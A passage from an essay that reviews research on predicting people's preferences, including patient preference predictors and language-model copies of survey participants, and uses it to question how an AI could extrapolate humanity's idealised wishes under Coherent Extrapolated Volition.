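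In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in different conditions, and find out how the answers vary with traits such as age, religion and health. A computer could then use what the hospital knows about an unconscious patient to estimate what she would choose. In an earlier and very rough comparison, a simple rule based on what most people want had predicted patients' choices about as well as their relatives did.

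Brian Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version based on the patient herself. They would train a language model on material such as her emails, online posts and past medical decisions, so that it could answer as she would. They argue that this is feasible and desirable, but they do not test the tool against relatives.

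Wendler and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 patients about using statistics to predict people's treatment choices, and reported in 2016 that most would support it. This shows support for better information at the bedside, which is very different from support for letting a machine decide how everyone lives.

One objection critics raise is that even an accurate prediction can rest on the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of retired teachers with kidney failure refuse dialysis, and a doctor withholds it from Mrs Patel because she is a retired teacher. The prediction might be well founded, but her job has nothing to do with why she would accept or refuse. She might think about pain, her garden and her grandchildren. The personalised version partly avoids this problem because it can draw on what she has written about her grandchildren, although nobody may be able to tell whether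 that produced its prediction.

Critics also say that a predictor ignores an unconscious patient's freedom to choose, since she might have made a choice that surprised everyone, including herself. In *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* (2022), Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler consider such objections and conclude that they give no reason to reject the predictor. An unconscious patient won't exercise her freedom whatever the doctors do, and giving her the treatment she would have chosen is a good way to respect her. A patient who would rather have her daughter decide, even if the daughter guesses worse, could say so in advance. The hospital could also show the daughter the prediction without making her follow it.

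These replies are convincing in Mrs Patel's case, but they depend heavily on her being unconscious. If she wakes up, the doctors will ask her, and her answer will override any prediction. CEV would predict the wishes of people who could answer for themselves. It would also correct those wishes, which a patient preference predictor isn't meant to do. The closest medical parallel would be a hospital that treated Mrs Patel, while she was awake, according to a model's prediction of what she would want if she were wiser.

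### Language-model copies of living people

The best-known attempt to simulate many individuals at once is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. They compared the model's responses with the person's own on a long social survey, a personality test and several economic games.

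The copies' headline accuracy of 85 per cent on the survey is relative to how consistently the participants answered it themselves. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time. The copies matched the participants' answers about 69 per cent of the time, and 69 is 85 per cent of 81. Dividing this way is reasonable, since no copy can be expected to predict someone better than she predicts herself. Copies based only on facts such as age, sex and race scored 71 per cent on the same scale, so two hours of conversation helped considerably.

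The copies did less well, scoring about 66 per cent, in the economic games, where people divide money or decide whether to trust each other. This matters because the games are closer to decisions, and people who say they are generous don't always share.

A larger test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It built copies of people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their copies, covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers averaged only about 0.2, which means the copies' answers account for about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation between people.

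The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, a copy can match most people's answers without capturing how any of them differ. Correlation measures only how well the copies capture those differences. The new studies also included unfamiliar tasks, whereas the survey covered subjects that people are likely to mention in an interview about their lives.

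In the 2025 test, the copies were more accurate for participants who were more educated, richer and politically moderate. An AI could give everyone's volition the same weight and still represent some people much less accurately than others. Ines works nights and has written very little that a model could learn from, so the AI might represent her less accurately than her neighbours. Officials, by contrast, can count her vote correctly without knowing anything about her, though Brazil's paper ballots show that voting can also fail less educated people.

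Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so newer copies may be more accurate. But better models can't remove the inconsistency in people's own answers, and they may not make up for information nobody has recorded.

### Right about the total and wrong about Ines

CEV might not need accurate copies of individuals if, as Yudkowsky suggests, the AI only has to be right about the population as a whole. A made-up example with 100 people shows how a model can be right about the population without being right about each person.

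| | Model predicts A | Model predicts B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 40 | 20 |
| Prefers B | 20 | 20 |

The model correctly predicts that 60 people prefer A. But it is wrong about 40 individuals, and its predictions for those who prefer B are no better than chance. These errors don't matter if the AI only has to choose between A and B for everyone, because they cancel out. They would matter if it used the same predictions to decide how to treat each person, or to give people a say over what concerns them individually.

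Park and colleagues also tested average effects by repeating five published experiments with their participants and with the copies. Both groups reproduced the average effect in the same four experiments and failed to in the fifth. The copies also estimated the effect sizes very well. In the 2025 mega-study, however, giving the copies detailed information about individuals hardly improved their predictions of averages. So a builder who cares only about averages may gain little from modelling people closely, and has less reason to override someone who, like Marta, refuses to be modelled.

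An average can also be misleading when CEV gives more weight to strong wishes. A model might describe the typical person perfectly and still lead to defeat for the minority that CEV's weighting was meant to help. The mega-study's copies gave less varied answers than the people did, so they tended to miss extremes. In the earlier example, where 60 people weakly prefer A and 10 strongly prefer B, B wins 80 to 60 if each of the 10 wishes has a strength of 8. If the copies put that strength at only 5, B loses 60 to 50.

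### AI representatives in group decisions

Daniel Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to stand in for particular people while a group looked for a statement its members could agree on. They judged a stand-in by whether the outcome was equivalent to the one the group would have reached with the person taking part. They found that training models for this role is feasible.

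This test is more demanding than a survey because a stand-in has to respond to what others propose. It is also close to what CEV needs, because an AI extrapolating people has to predict how they would influence one another. But this standard would also count the election official who fills in Fred's ballot while he sleeps as a perfect representative. The work also dealt with people's actual opinions and did not try to improve them.

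In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras consider using such stand-ins for people who would otherwise abstain. Language models gave inconsistent answers on complicated ballots, but voting rules designed to represent people proportionally made the results less sensitive to these errors. The rule for combining votes can therefore make up for some bad modelling. But if the models all make the same mistake, a proportional rule will carry it into the result.

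A stand-in that votes for an abstainer is easier to defend if she can see how it voted and switch it off, because she would then have delegated her vote. Under CEV she could do neither, and would only be counted among the people whose volition is extrapolated.

### Predictions that nobody can check

All of these tests compare predictions with answers people gave, such as patients' statements about which treatments they would want or participants' survey responses. CEV needs predictions of what idealised people would want, and since those people don't exist, researchers have no answers to check the predictions against. A model that correctly predicts every opinion Ines holds today could still be wrong about all the opinions her idealised self would reach.

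Researchers can check the shortest extrapolations. Fred's helper can open both boxes and see whether he reaches for the diamond. Researchers could also predict how 500 people's views on pensions would change over a weekend of reading and discussion, seal the predictions, and ask the participants afterwards. This would test part of "knew more" and "thought faster", and a model that failed would be a poor basis for more ambitious extrapolations. I would trust a CEV project more if it had passed many tests like this, but predicting changes over a weekend wouldn't show that the model could predict changes over fifty years.

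For longer periods, a model could read what people wrote at 20 and predict what they believe at 60. But ageing differs from idealisation, because some people become wiser and others become bitter, and the designers want the AI to include only the first kind of change. To score the model, researchers would have to decide which of the 60-year-olds had improved, so they would be testing it partly against their own idea of wisdom.

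Researchers could also show someone her extrapolated wishes and ask whether she accepts them. She might say yes because the AI was right, because it argued persuasively, or because she trusted a machine that had been right before. Her agreement is better evidence if the AI hasn't tried to convince her, but she can't recognise wishes at a medium or long distance without a lot of convincing.

The experiments on taking part have a different weakness, in that very little was at stake. The Brown students earned about $25 in little more than half an hour, and the fine no longer applied to them afterward. People who care so much about a vote over a few cents may care far more about having one on the future of humanity. They may also care less, because a student risks almost nothing by keeping control of a laboratory game, while someone who fears extinction might gladly give up her vote to a reliable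 AI. No experiment can settle this by permanently imposing a ruler on one group and comparing it with another.

Waiting to see whether the prediction comes true would not provide a clean check either. If the AI predicts in 2030 what Ines will want in 2080, she may live long enough to say whether it was right. But by then she will have spent fifty years under rules the AI based on that prediction, and those rules will have helped shape what she wants.
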